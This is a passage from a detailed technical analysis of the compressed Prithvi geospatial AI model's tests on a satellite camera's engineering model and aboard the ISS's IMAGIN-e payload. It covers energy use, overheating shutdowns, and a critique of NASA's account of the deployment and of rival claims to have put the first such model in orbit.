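The largest change in any measure was 0.21 percentage points, in the F1 score for cloudy tiles, and a single tile accounts for it. The 32-bit model had wrongly marked 6 clear tiles as cloudy, and the 16-bit model marked 7. With 219 cloudy tiles found and 16 missed, the F1 score becomes

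$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 219}{2 \times 219 + 7 + 16} = 95.01\%$$

The flood scores rose slightly because rounding to 16 bits happened to move slightly more borderline pixels into the correct class than out of it. Rounding can push these pixels either way, so the rise doesn't mean that 16-bit precision is better for floods.

### Time and energy

Before using the engineering model, the team worked with an emulator they had built from commercial parts. It combined a Ubotica Myriad-2 module with a small industrial computer that had the same processor and memory as the camera's. Accuracy scores were identical on the emulator and the engineering model, and the time per tile differed by no more than a hundredth of a second.

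The table shows the engineering model's results for one scene of 88 tiles, with the emulator's energy use for comparison.

| Task | Time per tile | Time per scene | Peak memory | Average power | Energy | Energy, emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy or not | 5.35 s | 552 s | 634 MB | 6.41 W | 0.98 Wh | 0.72 Wh |
| Cloud maps | 5.49 s | 575 s | 636 MB | 6.39 W | 1.02 Wh | 0.76 Wh |
| Floods | 5.67 s | 597 s | 632 MB | 6.45 W | 1.07 Wh | 0.79 Wh |

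The energy figures are consistent with the others. Energy in watt-hours is average power in watts multiplied by time in seconds, divided by 3,600. For the cloudy-or-not task, that gives

$$E = \frac{6.41 \times 551.66}{3600} \approx 0.98 \text{ Wh}$$

The same calculation gives 1.02 and 1.07 for the other two tasks. One watt-hour would light a 10-watt bulb for six minutes.

The team measured power at the supply, so these figures cover the whole instrument, not just the AI chip. The engineering model drew between 1.45 and 1.48 watts more than the emulator on every task. This steady difference suggests that the engineering model has extra parts that stay on throughout, such as the control unit. Du and colleagues do not report the instrument's idle power, so it is unclear how much of the watt-hour is due to running the AI model.

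The times also exclude correcting and aligning the data cubes, which the camera maker's software had already done. In orbit, the Atom would have to do something similar before the model could start. In the cloudy-or-not test, which began with a finished cube, the 88 tiles took 471 of the 552 seconds. The other 81 seconds probably went on loading the scene, cutting it into tiles and saving the results.

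### Most of the time goes on the encoder

The flood head has more than twenty times as many weights as the cloudy-or-not head, but it adds only 0.32 seconds per tile, so the encoder must take up nearly all of each run. Running all three tasks on a scene, with the encoder repeated for each task, would take 1,724 seconds, or almost 29 minutes. If the encoder ran once per tile and passed its output to all three heads, this would drop to about ten minutes.

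Repeating the encoder also makes it hard to save time by skipping cloudy tiles. The satellite could check each tile for cloud and then map floods only on the clear ones. With separate models, the check takes 5.35 seconds per tile and skipping the flood model saves 5.67 seconds per cloudy tile, so this approach saves time only if more than 94% of the tiles are cloudy. With a shared encoder, the check would add almost no time, and skipping a cloudy tile would save only the flood head's short run time.

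The AI chip, a Myriad-2, was not especially fast. The encoder needs about 4.2 billion multiplications per tile, so the chip managed roughly 0.8 billion a second. The Atom's two cores would together manage 2.7 billion a second if each completed one multiplication per clock cycle. Real programs fall well short of such rates, so the Atom might have been slower than the Myriad-2 in practice. Du and colleagues give no time for the Atom alone, so it is unclear from their results how much the AI chip helped. One possible reason for the Myriad-2's low speed is that it is older than vision transformers and was designed for other kinds of image network.

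### Whether the full Prithvi would have fitted

Memory use was about 635 megabytes, nearly a third of the 2 gigabytes available. The compact encoder's weights take up only 37 megabytes of that at 16 bits. An uncompressed scene with all 50 bands is about 440 megabytes, so image data may account for most of the rest.

The original encoder would take about 579 megabytes at 16 bits. If everything else stayed the same, total memory use would rise to around 1.2 gigabytes, which would still fit. The AI chip's own memory could be a tighter limit, but the preprint gives no figure for it.

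Speed would have been a clearer problem than memory. The original encoder needs 14.5 times as many multiplications as the compact one. At the same rate, it would take about 78 seconds per tile, or nearly two hours and roughly 12 watt-hours per scene. Compression therefore seems to have mattered at least as much for time and energy as for memory on this hardware.

### One scene compared with one orbit

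A Kanyini tile is 16.8 kilometres wide and covers 282 square kilometres, so the 88 tiles of a scene cover about 24,800 square kilometres, roughly the area of Vermont.

According to the South Australian Space Industry Centre, Kanyini flies 516 kilometres above the Earth at 27,386 kilometres per hour. The Earth's radius is about 6,371 kilometres, so one orbit takes

$$T = \frac{2\pi\,(6{,}371+516)}{27{,}386} \approx 1.58 \text{ hours}$$

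An orbit takes about 95 minutes. Processing one scene for one task takes about a tenth of that, so the camera could process at most nine or ten scenes per orbit. It would have to draw more than 6 watts the whole time and might not be able to take any images.

While the model processes a scene, the satellite moves about 4,000 kilometres over the ground, roughly the width of Australia. Whether this delay matters depends on where the next ground station is. Kanyini sends its images through a worldwide network of stations run by the Norwegian company KSAT. If a station is already in view, sending the raw scene may be quicker. At 100 megabits per second, which Zhang and colleagues measured on another satellite, a 440-megabyte scene would take about 35 seconds to send, and a computer on the ground could then process it much faster than the camera could. If the next station is ten minutes or more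 away, the satellite could have a flood map ready by the time it gets there.

These estimates assume that the flight camera would perform like its copy. Du and colleagues describe the two as electrically and functionally equivalent, so the time and memory figures should carry over fairly well. But the copy ran in a laboratory, where air carries heat away. Electronics are harder to cool in a vacuum, and heat later interrupted the model's first runs on the space station.

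### How Kanyini lost its camera

Kanyini's first images appeared on 28 February 2025, more than six months after launch, while engineers were still checking and calibrating the camera. SmartSat CRC's *Kanyini* (2025), published the same day, describes several AI applications for the satellite as still in development. It also describes Du testing onboard AI in SmartSat's Adelaide laboratory to prepare for experiments in orbit.

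On 8 July 2025, SmartSat CRC announced that a fault had disabled the payload interface computer, which links the satellite to its camera and its other payload, a radio receiver that collects data from sensors on the ground. The rest of the satellite still worked, and engineers could receive data about its condition. SmartSat did not know the root cause but said solar radiation appeared to be responsible. Charged particles from the Sun can corrupt a computer's memory or permanently damage its circuits.

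The fault made it impossible to run Prithvi on Kanyini. The Myriad-2 is inside the camera, so operators could no longer send it a model or read its results, even if the chip was undamaged.

The camera had taken just over 50 images by then, so the 40 scenes that Du and colleagues used to adapt the model were probably most of what the satellite ever produced.

### NASA's account and the preprint

Published accounts disagree about whether the model reached Kanyini:

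| Source | Date | Account |
|---|---|---|
| SmartSat CRC | 8 July 2025 | Communication with the camera is no longer possible |
| Du and colleagues | 1 December 2025 | The fault made testing on Kanyini in orbit impossible, so the team used the engineering model |
| NASA | 7 May 2026 | The team uploaded the model to Kanyini and to the space station, and tested it on both |
| Coordinates, reprinting NASA's revised text | June 2026 | The same as NASA's first version, with a mention of the preprint |

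The evidence strongly supports the preprint. Five of its nine authors, including Du, worked at SmartSat CRC, which led the Kanyini mission. One of them, Nick Manser, was SmartSat's lead engineer on the project (SmartSat CRC, 2025). They were in a position to know what had run on the satellite, and they had no reason to leave out a successful test on a second spacecraft, which would have strengthened their paper. Their account also agrees with a notice SmartSat published five months earlier, before anyone had a claim about Prithvi to defend.

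NASA's article gives no date or results for a run on Kanyini. The caption of its main photograph mentions only a platform aboard the space station.

NASA's account would still be incorrect even if the team sent the model to Kanyini before the fault without running it, because the article also describes tests of flood and cloud detection on "two different orbiting platforms". No other source mentions such an upload.

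NASA's mistake may come from the preprint's wording. The abstract mentions validation in "two representative flight environments", and a later passage describes uploading the converted model to the Kanyini emulator. A reader could easily think both refer to the satellite itself.

Neither NASA nor SmartSat appears to have published a correction. NASA's revised article still makes the claim about Kanyini, but now refers readers to a paper that contradicts it. Other outlets have repeated the claim, including MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East in *NASA and IBM's Prithvi AI Model Reaches Orbit in First-Ever Deployment*. That article's wording closely follows NASA's, so it isn't independent evidence.

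### Conflicting dates for the fault

SmartSat's later publications give different dates for the loss of the camera. Its November 2025 annual report says July 2025, and SASIC says mid-2025. But SmartSat CRC's *Space R&D on the Frontline of Bushfire Resilience* (2026) gives early 2025, and its *Finding fires faster using SmokeScout project's onboard AI* (2026) gives early 2026. Both articles mention the fault only in passing, to explain why SmokeScout, an AI system that detects smoke, could not be tested on Kanyini as planned.

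The 2026 date can't be right, because SmartSat announced the loss of contact in July 2025 and the preprint described it that December. The date matters because, if contact had lasted until 2026, Prithvi could have run on the satellite in the second half of 2025.

The fault is also very unlikely to have occurred in early 2025. The camera was still being calibrated at the end of February, and the July notice described the fault as recent. Fabrice Marre and Andrew Barton, who wrote the article that gives the early 2025 date, also co-wrote the preprint, which dates the fault to mid-2025, so the date in their article is probably a mistake.

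## The run aboard the International Space Station

After Kanyini lost its camera, the team still had one computer in orbit, IMAGIN-e, on the outside of the space station. The model's first runs overheated that computer, which shut itself down. With fewer processor cores switched on, the model completed every experiment and scored the same as on the ground.

### The payload and its cameras

Thales Alenia Space assembled and tested IMAGIN-e (ISS Mounted Accessible Global Imaging Nod-e) in Madrid, and Microsoft supplied the software framework for its applications. The payload reached the station on 23 March 2024 aboard a Dragon cargo ship, according to Thales Alenia Space's *IMAGIN-e Space Edge Computing demonstration payload reached the International Space Station*. Thales Alenia Space planned to operate it for one year, with the option of a second. A robotic arm installed it on Bartolomeo,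 a platform that Airbus runs for outside customers on Europe's Columbus module (Airbus' *Easy access to low Earth orbit*).

The computer has 16 ARM Cortex-A72 cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of storage. It has no AI chip like Kanyini's, so Prithvi ran entirely on the CPU.

The payload's main camera, which the power fault had disabled, is a HyperScout-M, a smaller model from the same manufacturer as Kanyini's camera. The second camera, which takes ordinary colour pictures, works but is out of focus.

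Alejandro Mousist, a Thales Alenia Space engineer and co-author of the Prithvi preprint, has tried to restore the blurred pictures. In *Real-Time Blind Defocus Deblurring for Earth Observation* (2025), he attributes the blur to a probable mechanical miscalibration. He had no sharp pictures from this camera for training, so he artificially blurred Sentinel-2 images and trained a network to restore them. On IMAGIN-e, the network takes about five minutes per picture. The results are good enough for mapping water and coarse outlines, but not for finding small objects.

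Sharpening would not have made these pictures suitable for compact Prithvi, which also needs a near-infrared band that the colour camera doesn't record.

### One package for three computers

The deployment went as follows:

1. The Adelaide team converted the encoder and task heads to ONNX, the exchange format it had also used for Kanyini.
2. It packed the model, a set of test images and all the necessary software into a container.
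3. It ran the container on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.
4. Thales Alenia Space ran it on the engineering model of IMAGIN-e's computer.
5. The partners sent the container to the space station and started it by command from the ground.
6. The payload sent down its outputs and logs, and the partners compared them with the results from the ground.

A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs. IMAGIN-e's applications run without an internet connection, so they can't download missing libraries. If the team had left one out, it would have had to send up another file. Software called K3s starts and manages the containers on the payload, and Microsoft's framework gives them a standard way to reach the cameras and spacecraft data.

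The Raspberry Pi was useful for a first test because it has the same type of processor core as IMAGIN-e. It has fewer cores and less memory, so Du and colleagues used it to check that the program worked, not to measure its speed.

Converting the model was simpler here than for Kanyini's AI chip. On both the Raspberry Pi and the engineering model, the weights stayed at 32 bits, and every score matched the workstation's to two decimal places.

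The team describes the test images only as representative of typical mission scenes. They were probably Kanyini's, because the scores from orbit matched those from the Raspberry Pi and the engineering model, and those came from Kanyini's test tiles. If the full cloud and flood test sets went up, they contained 1,672 tiles. At 16 bits per value, one tile in four bands takes up

$$224 \times 224 \times 4 \times 2 \approx 401{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

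and the whole set about 670 megabytes before compression. The encoder and three heads take up about 88 megabytes, or 234 if each task has its own copy of the encoder. The images may therefore have been a larger upload than the model. On a satellite with a working camera, the operators would not need to send them.

### Why the computer shut down

In the first runs, Prithvi used so much of the processor that the computer approached its temperature limit and automatically shut down, apparently more than once. This had not happened in the laboratory. The operators then reduced the number of active cores, and the temperature stayed stable through the remaining experiments.

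Outside the station, there is no air to carry heat away from the circuit board. The heat has to pass through solid parts or a heat pipe to an outer surface, which gives it off as infrared radiation. A heat pipe is a sealed tube in which a liquid evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cold end, moving heat without a pump.

The power that a surface radiates is

$$P = \varepsilon\,\sigma A\,T^4$$

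Here $A$ is the area of the radiating surface, $T$ its temperature in kelvins, $\varepsilon$ its emissivity, which is close to 1 for a good radiator, and $\sigma$ the Stefan-Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power). A panel 10 centimetres square with an emissivity of 0.9 radiates 3.8 watts at 20 °C and 6.1 watts at 57 °C. If it faces the Sun and absorbs a fifth of the sunlight, it takes in about 2.7 watts. At 57 °C, that leaves 3.4 watts of cooling for the electronics, before counting heat from the Earth and the station.

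Switching off cores reduces the heat the processor produces each second. The job takes longer and may use about as much total energy, but the heat has more time to escape.

Du and colleagues suggest that the laboratory tests probably missed the problem because the thermal environment and the thresholds of the computer's protection circuits were different. They do not say how much each difference contributed. The difference in thresholds also qualifies their description of the engineering model as electrically and functionally equivalent to the flight unit, since the engineering model could reproduce Prithvi's output exactly without reliably showing how long the flight computer could run at full load.

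### Other heat tests on the same computer

Before IMAGIN-e flew, Mousist (2023) studied this problem in *Autonomous Payload Thermal Control*, testing the same type of computer on the ground under a heavy artificial load, with a temperature limit of 55 °C. He used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to control how many cores were on and how fast they ran. In one early trial, the computer reached the limit in under 25 seconds. After about 30 trials, the controller could keep it below the limit for more than 12 hours.

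He expected the controller would have to adapt again in space and might perform badly while it did. He therefore recommended a separate safeguard, such as cutting power to the processor when it got too hot. The shutdowns during the Prithvi runs look like such a safeguard.

In September 2025, Mousist tested a newer version in orbit. He reserved one core for the control software and put the other 15 under continuous load (Mousist, 2025, *ASTREA*). The flight computer had only a passive heat pipe for cooling, while the laboratory computer had fans. He set the temperature limit at 57 °C.

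For some tests, he added a small language model that took a summary of recent results and recommended how much the controller should try new settings rather than repeat those that had worked. He first gave it a new summary every 15 minutes, then every 90 minutes, about the time the station takes to circle the Earth. The table shows averages for 24-hour tests. A step is one round of measuring the temperature and adjusting the cores.

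| Set-up in orbit | Times over the limit | Average run before exceeding it | Processor capacity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 66 | 450 steps | 40% |
| With advice every 15 minutes | 82 | 364 steps | 23% |
| With advice every 90 minutes | 22 | 1,555 steps | 48% |

The 15-minute advice made things worse. The language model sometimes took eight minutes to answer, and by then the station could have moved from sunlight into shadow. The 90-minute advice worked better because consecutive orbits are usually similar.

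The size of the improvement is uncertain. Averages such as 22.33 breaches of the limit suggest only three tests per set-up. Both comparisons use the same figures for the controller alone, so Mousist apparently did not repeat that test alongside each version with advice. The sunlight the station receives per orbit changes over weeks, which could account for some of the difference.

Even the best set-up exceeded the limit 22 times a day, though it used less than half of the processor's capacity on average. IMAGIN-e evidently can't run all its cores at full speed for long, which fits the experience with Prithvi. The count of 16 cores therefore overstates the computing power available for sustained work.

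The ground results make the cause of the shutdowns less clear. In the laboratory, the controller alone exceeded its temperature limit 89 times in 24 hours while using only 16% of the processor's capacity, so the computer could overheat on the ground too, despite the fans. The tests do not show which environment cooled the computer better, because the temperature limits may have differed between ground and orbit and the laboratory was not air-conditioned at night. But the vacuum may not have been the only cause of the shutdowns, and a lower cut-off on the flight unit could have been just as important.

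The language model had 1.54 billion weights, about five times as many as the original Prithvi, although Mousist stored each one in only 4 bits. Limited memory was therefore probably not the reason Prithvi had to be compressed for IMAGIN-e. The original 1.2-gigabyte encoder would have fitted in the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory, unless the operators restricted each application to a small share. The deblurring network had only 300 megabytes of ordinary memory and three shared cores. Compression more clearly helped to limit heat, because the original Prithvi needs 14.5 times as many multiplications per tile as the compressed version.

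### What the matching scores prove

Du and colleagues report that the scores from orbit exactly matched those from the Raspberry Pi and the engineering model. They describe the underlying outputs as virtually identical, with negligible arithmetic differences. Such differences can occur even when the scores match, because computers round numbers and the order in which they add them can change the result.

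For example, a 32-bit floating-point number near ten million can only be a whole number. If a program adds 0.4 to 10,000,000, the result rounds back to 10,000,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. If it first adds the two 0.4s to get 0.8, the total rounds to 10,000,001. A program that divides its work among a different number of cores may add numbers in a different order. In a neural network, the different order might change the probability of cloud from 0.834121 to 0.834122, which has no effect on the label.

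The scores are also less sensitive to small changes than the outputs, so the direct comparison of outputs is stronger evidence than the matching scores. In the cloud-or-not test, one tile out of 792 changes the accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, so a single changed label would usually show. But the cloud maps for those tiles contain nearly 40 million pixels, and almost 4,000 of them would have to change from right to wrong to lower the accuracy by 0.01 points.

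Together, they show that the model reached the station intact, that its software worked there, and that the onboard computer did the same calculations on the same images as the computers on the ground. This is a real engineering result, because a damaged file, an incompatible library or repeated shutdowns could have prevented it.

The images, labels and weights were all fixed before the upload, so the scores in orbit could have differed from those on the ground only if something had gone wrong. The run was therefore not a new test of how well Prithvi detects clouds or floods, although NASA described the researchers as testing the model's detection performance in orbit.

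Before the model can detect anything in a new image, the camera has to take a usable picture, and software has to correct its brightness, align its colour bands and cut it into tiles. The run did not test any of these steps.

The model would also have needed to adapt to the new camera, the HyperScout-M, but the team had no usable images from it to retrain the heads. The cloud head had performed badly on Kanyini's images before retraining. The HyperScout-M resembles Kanyini's camera, so the problem might have been smaller, but the team could not check. Even if the power fault had cleared during the tests and the computer had worked perfectly, the model could have performed badly on live images.

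### Missing measurements

Du and colleagues describe the orbital run in a few paragraphs. Their table of scores covers five set-ups on the ground, including the engineering model, but has no separate entry for the flight computer. They also leave out:

- the date and number of runs, and how many tiles the model processed
- how many times the computer shut down, and at what temperature
- how many cores were active in the successful runs
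- the time per tile, memory use, power and energy
- any errors caused by radiation

The payload sent down runtime logs, so some of these figures probably exist. The team did not publish speed or power measurements for IMAGIN-e's engineering model either.

The speed is hard to estimate without the number of cores. If each core completed one multiplication per clock cycle, all 16 cores running at their top speed of 2 gigahertz would need 0.13 seconds for the encoder's 4.2 billion multiplications per tile, while a single core at 1 gigahertz would need 4.2 seconds. Even the slower case would be a little faster than the AI chip in Kanyini's camera. This suggests the model could remain practical with most of the cores switched off, but only a measurement could confirm it.

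Radiation in orbit includes charged particles that can change a single bit in a computer's memory. The effect on a 32-bit model weight depends on which bit changes. For a weight of 0.5, changing the last bit would make almost no difference, but changing one of the bits that set the number's scale would turn it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which could ruin every output that depends on it. The matching results suggest that no serious error of this kind affected the images the partners compared. They are weak evidence of how often one would occur over months of continuous use, especially since the length of the runs is unknown.

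Most of the evidence for the run comes from the people who carried it out. Du and colleagues thank Thales Alenia Space for providing evidence of the demonstration, and an engineer from the company is a co-author. There is no particular reason to doubt their account, which includes the shutdowns and the failed camera, but outsiders can't yet examine the logs.

### IMAGIN-e since the run

The payload was still in use on 30 January 2026, two months after the team posted its preprint, according to Thales Alenia Space. The company's announcement that day included pictures of Shanghai, Mount Fuji and the Sundarbans mangrove forest, all credited to IMAGIN-e's hyperspectral camera. Two of them use false colour to highlight vegetation, which normally requires near infrared, a band the other camera lacks. The credit is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' statement that the hyperspectral camera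 had produced no operational data. The pictures are undated, so the camera may have taken them during early checks, before the fault, or engineers may have restored it after the Prithvi tests.

If the camera is working again, the team could collect and label its images, retrain the heads and try the experiment they originally planned. Neither the team nor Thales Alenia Space appears to have announced such a run.

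SmokeScout, the smoke detector that had also lost its chance to fly on Kanyini, first ran aboard the space station, on a computer with no camera to supply images, according to SmartSat CRC (2026). The description fits IMAGIN-e, although SmartSat does not name the payload. In mid-June 2026, the developers put SmokeScout on YAM-6, a satellite owned by Loft Orbital. In one YAM-6 scene, it flagged an area of about 19.5 square kilometres for smoke.

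## Whether it was the first

Prithvi was probably the first geospatial foundation model to run in orbit with a published method and test scores. NASA's broader claim, that it was the first such model in orbit at all, is doubtful. JigonGPT, a Chinese model for interpreting satellite images, was in orbit by January 2025, before Prithvi's run. A much larger Chinese model surveyed an urban area from orbit that November. Too little is public about either Chinese model to tell whether it is a geospatial foundation model like Prithvi.

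### The wording of the claim

NASA called Prithvi "the first geospatial foundation model to be deployed in orbit", and Kevin Murphy called it "the first model of its kind" to get there. Du and colleagues had made much the same claim five months earlier, listing "the first onboard deployment and execution of a GeoFM" (geospatial foundation model) among their contributions.

Two words in these claims are ambiguous. One is "geospatial", which could describe the data a model learned from or the images people use it on. Prithvi is geospatial in both senses, but a language model with an added image encoder might be geospatial only in its use.

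"Deployed" could mean that a copy of the model is stored in orbit, that the model has run there, or that operators use it routinely. If storage is enough, a rival model uploaded before Prithvi would have been deployed first. If routine use is required, Prithvi does not qualify, because it only processed test images that the team had sent up. The preprint's word "execution" is a more useful standard, since it requires the model to have run in orbit and produced an output.

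### Language models got there earlier

The claim would be false without the word "geospatial". ADA Space, a Chengdu company also known as GuoXing Aerospace, launched a satellite on 24 September 2024 and had tested an "AI large model" on it 13 times by 5 October, using several types of questions, according to Xinhua's *China's in-orbit satellite performs AI large-model tests* (2024). *SpaceMoE* (2026), a paper on running AI across groups of satellites, lists these tests as the first reported use of a large language model in orbit. Prithvi-EO-2.0, the version that the Adelaide team compressed, was not yet out when the tests took place.

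In November 2025, the same company uploaded Qwen3, a general language model from Alibaba, to satellites already in orbit. Operators sent it questions and received answers within two minutes, Xinhua reported in *China's tech firm deploys AI model in orbit* (2026). Being able to answer questions about floods in words does not enable Qwen3 to mark the flooded pixels in a satellite image with four colour bands.

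ADA Space claimed that Qwen3 was the first general-purpose large model uploaded to a working constellation. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) made a broader claim, describing a satellite it launched in February 2026 as the world's first with a large AI model, dedicated to sustainable urban development. ADA Space's tests had disproved that claim more than a year earlier, unless the stated purpose is part of it.

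### JigonGPT

JigonGPT is a more serious rival because its developers built it to interpret satellite images. They came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Wuhan University. The main account is the institute's own statement, *The Intelligent Machine Center has developed a space-based large-scale model* (2025).

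The developers added an image encoder to Aquila, a language model from the Beijing academy, producing a model with 1.02 billion weights. They then used distillation and quantization (storing weights in fewer bits) to fit it on a satellite's computer. The final version has 0.23 billion weights, a cut of 77%. It is about 12 times as large as compact Prithvi's encoder but smaller than the original Prithvi.

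They sent the model to Dongfang Huiyan Gaofen 01, an Earth-imaging satellite, in 12 sessions. The link kept dropping out, so they wrote software that could resume interrupted transfers of files up to 1,024 megabytes. At 32 bits per weight, the model would take up 920 megabytes. That is about 77 megabytes per session, slightly more than the size of compact Prithvi's whole encoder. Quantization probably made the real file smaller.

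#### The dates

The Institute of Computing Technology gave two figures for JigonGPT's time in orbit: over 100 days as of 10 May 2025, and over 140 days. Both can be true, since 140 is more than 100, and the institute may have counted from different events, such as the end of the upload and the start of regular operation. The lower figure means the model was in orbit by 30 January 2025, and the higher one means it was there by late December 2024.

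The news report *China Launches First Space-Based Large AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) dates the satellite's launch to 3 February 2024, more than ten months before the upload was complete. Earlier in the article, however, it describes the model as part of a payload that launched "in February". A reader in May 2025 would take this to mean February 2025, which is too recent for 140 days in orbit.

Prithvi almost certainly ran later than that. The team had first retrained Prithvi's task heads on 40 scenes from Kanyini, whose first images appeared on 28 February 2025, so the run on the space station was probably in the middle or second half of 2025.

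#### Whether it is a geospatial foundation model

JigonGPT grew out of a large language model, so in that respect it is clearly a foundation model. Its institute says it can interpret images, hold a dialogue about them and generate instructions. The institute also used it to run a virtual character with accounts on the Chinese social networks Weibo and Xiaohongshu.

It is unclear what JigonGPT learned from images of the Earth. The institute did not say how the developers trained the image encoder, how many satellite images they used, where the images came from, or whether they could add new tasks with few labels. Its statement calls another Chinese model, Kongtian Lingmou, a leading ground-based foundation model for satellite images, but the developers built JigonGPT on Aquila. They could have trained the image encoder broadly on satellite images, or taken one trained on everyday photographs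 and adjusted it with a modest set of captioned satellite images. JigonGPT would resemble Prithvi only if its encoder had the broad training.

The one published score does not help much. After compression, JigonGPT scored 39.91% on BLEU-4, a measure of how closely a model's text matches a reference text:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, $p_2$ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. $B$ lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference.

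Suppose the reference caption for an image is "a bridge crosses the frozen river near the town". A caption that only leaves out "frozen" makes no factual mistake, but it scores 61%. The shares of its one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match the reference are 8/8, 6/7, 4/6 and 2/5, and the length penalty is 0.88. A caption that includes "frozen" but mistakes the bridge for a road scores 75%. Because BLEU-4 rewards similar wording, a score of 39.91% gives little indication of how often JigonGPT identifies the right objects. The score also can't be compared with Prithvi's IoU scores for maps.

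The institute reported that compression had reduced performance on this measure by 5.2%. But it gave no results from orbit, no example of an image that JigonGPT had interpreted there and no comparison with results on the ground. zhangxinyue describes the model as fully functional in orbit, also without giving results.

### Zhejiang Lab's large model

On 14 May 2025, China launched 12 satellites that carry computers for AI, as China Daily reported in *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025). Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, calls them the first part of its Three-Body Computing Constellation, which it plans to expand to more than a thousand satellites. ADA Space built the satellites, according to its draft listing document at HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange. The company also describes them as its own first space computing centre, so it is easy to count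 the same satellites as two projects. Zhejiang Lab's list of models in orbit includes a version of Qwen with 600 million weights, which may be the Qwen3 that ADA Space announced.

The relevant model is a "remote sensing model" with 8 billion weights, more than 400 times as many as compact Prithvi's encoder. According to CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, it surveyed 189 square kilometres in northwest China in November 2025 and identified stadiums and bridges despite heavy snow. That area is about two-thirds the size of a single Kanyini tile.

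江 and 陈 (2026) date the survey to 10 November 2024 in *三体计算星座实现星间组网突破 十个AI模型完成在轨验证*, a report for the newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The year must be a misprint for 2025, because they also write that the satellites launched in May 2025. With the year corrected, their report matches CGTN's on the month, area and targets.

This survey may have come before or after Prithvi's run, which could have taken place in any month up to November 2025. The constellation's large remote sensing model may have reached orbit long before the survey. 江 and 陈 report that engineers uploaded six of the constellation's ten models and algorithms from the ground, but the examples they name do not include this one, so it was probably aboard at launch in May 2025. If "deployed" means only stored in orbit, it too may have been deployed before Prithvi.

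The survey also seems to go further than Prithvi's test in one respect, because the snow suggests that the model worked on recent images. But neither report confirms that a satellite took the pictures and analysed them on the same occasion. The first test that 江 and 陈 describe as covering every step from taking an image to sending down the result took place in February 2026. Three satellites worked together to find water under ice, using a different model, which extracts land-surface features.

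The reports also do not explain how Zhejiang Lab trained the 8-billion-weight model or how many bridges it missed. The only accuracy figure they give, 99%, is for an astronomy model that sorts gamma-ray bursts. That model also has 8 billion weights, so both may have been built from the same model, possibly a general language model. If so, it is unclear, as with JigonGPT, how much the remote sensing model learned from images of the Earth.

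Zhejiang Lab's own material does not fill these gaps. A presentation on its Earth and space science centre (Zhejiang Lab, 2026) names the constellation and GeoGPT, the lab's geoscience model, but not the remote sensing model. A year after the launch, China Daily's *Chinese aerospace leaders engage industrial thrust* (2026) repeated the number of weights but did not describe the design. It also mentioned Fuxi, a weather model with 150 million weights. Weather models describe the atmosphere rather than the land surface, so Fuxi would be a rival only under a wider definition of "geospatial".

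*SpaceMoE* lists one more Chinese candidate, a traffic analysis model that ADA Space had in orbit by September 2025 to process satellite images. The model's name suggests that it does only one task, in which case it would not be a foundation model.

### TerraMind

TerraMind, the model from IBM and the European Space Agency, is clearly a geospatial foundation model. ESA says it was trained on more than nine million samples of eight types, and anyone can download it. It is unclear when TerraMind ran in orbit, or whether it had run there at all by the time of its developers' announcement.

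In a notice for a talk on 18 December 2025, ESA Φ-lab said that TerraMind "has been deployed on AI-eXpress", a group of three satellites led by the Italian company Planetek. The notice didn't include the deployment date, the satellite used or any results. Two weeks earlier, Marchand (2025), in *AI eXpress 1 Plus completes first generation in orbit AI satellite trio*, had described IBM as still deploying the smallest version of TerraMind. The third satellite had launched only on 28 November, according to Planetek Italia's *third AI eXpress satellite in orbit*, but the other two were already in orbit.

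By then, the Adelaide team had finished its run and posted its preprint. Two of the preprint's nine authors, Roberto Del Prete and Gabriele Meoni, worked at Φ-lab, which had helped create TerraMind. They would probably have known if their lab's model had already run in orbit, and they co-wrote a paper claiming that Prithvi was first. So TerraMind probably came second, by weeks or months.

### The four models by the same standards

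| | Compact Prithvi | JigonGPT | Zhejiang Lab's model | TerraMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad training on images of the Earth | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Range of tasks | Five on the ground, two in orbit | Image interpretation, dialogue, instructions | Finding several kinds of structure | Many on the ground |
| In orbit by | November 2025 | January 2025 | November 2025, probably May | December 2025 |
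| Published results from orbit | Scores identical to those on the ground | None | One survey, no error rate | None |
| New images | No | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
| Public description | Method, training data, scores | Outline of design and compression | Number of weights, one use | Full for the model, almost none for the run |

NASA's case for being first depends on how much outsiders can check. They can download the original Prithvi, look up its training data and follow the compression step by step. Du and colleagues also reported their failures, including the overheated computer and the missing camera. They had not released the compact model's code when they posted the preprint, so outsiders could build something similar but could not run the exact model that flew. Even so, none of the earlier candidates is described in enough detail to show that it had broad training on images of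 the Earth and adapted easily to new tasks.

*Onboard Deployment of Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, a review published by researchers in Shanghai in January 2026, gives this view some support. It describes the use of large foundation models on devices with limited resources as "largely unexplored" in the field. Its examples are a vision transformer on a drone and two methods for supplying satellites with models or updates, and they include no run in orbit. The researchers' location made them well placed to hear of JigonGPT, but they also left out Prithvi's run, which had been public for 12 days when they submitted the paper, so the omission of JigonGPT proves little.

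The case against NASA's claim is that JigonGPT was in orbit, on a satellite that photographs the Earth, before Prithvi could have run, and the lack of published detail does not change that. Its developers had designed it for satellite images and for more than one function, and they announced it six months before the preprint. Du and colleagues name seven missions in their survey of AI in orbit, none of them Chinese, and do not explain why JigonGPT would not count. NASA did not mention JigonGPT either, although by May 2026 the reports on Zhejiang Lab's model were also public. TechCrunch also overlooked JigonGPT when it credited a satellite called YAM-9 with the first reported use of a vision-language model in orbit, in April 2026 (Fernholz, 2026, *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*), though JigonGPT fits that description too.

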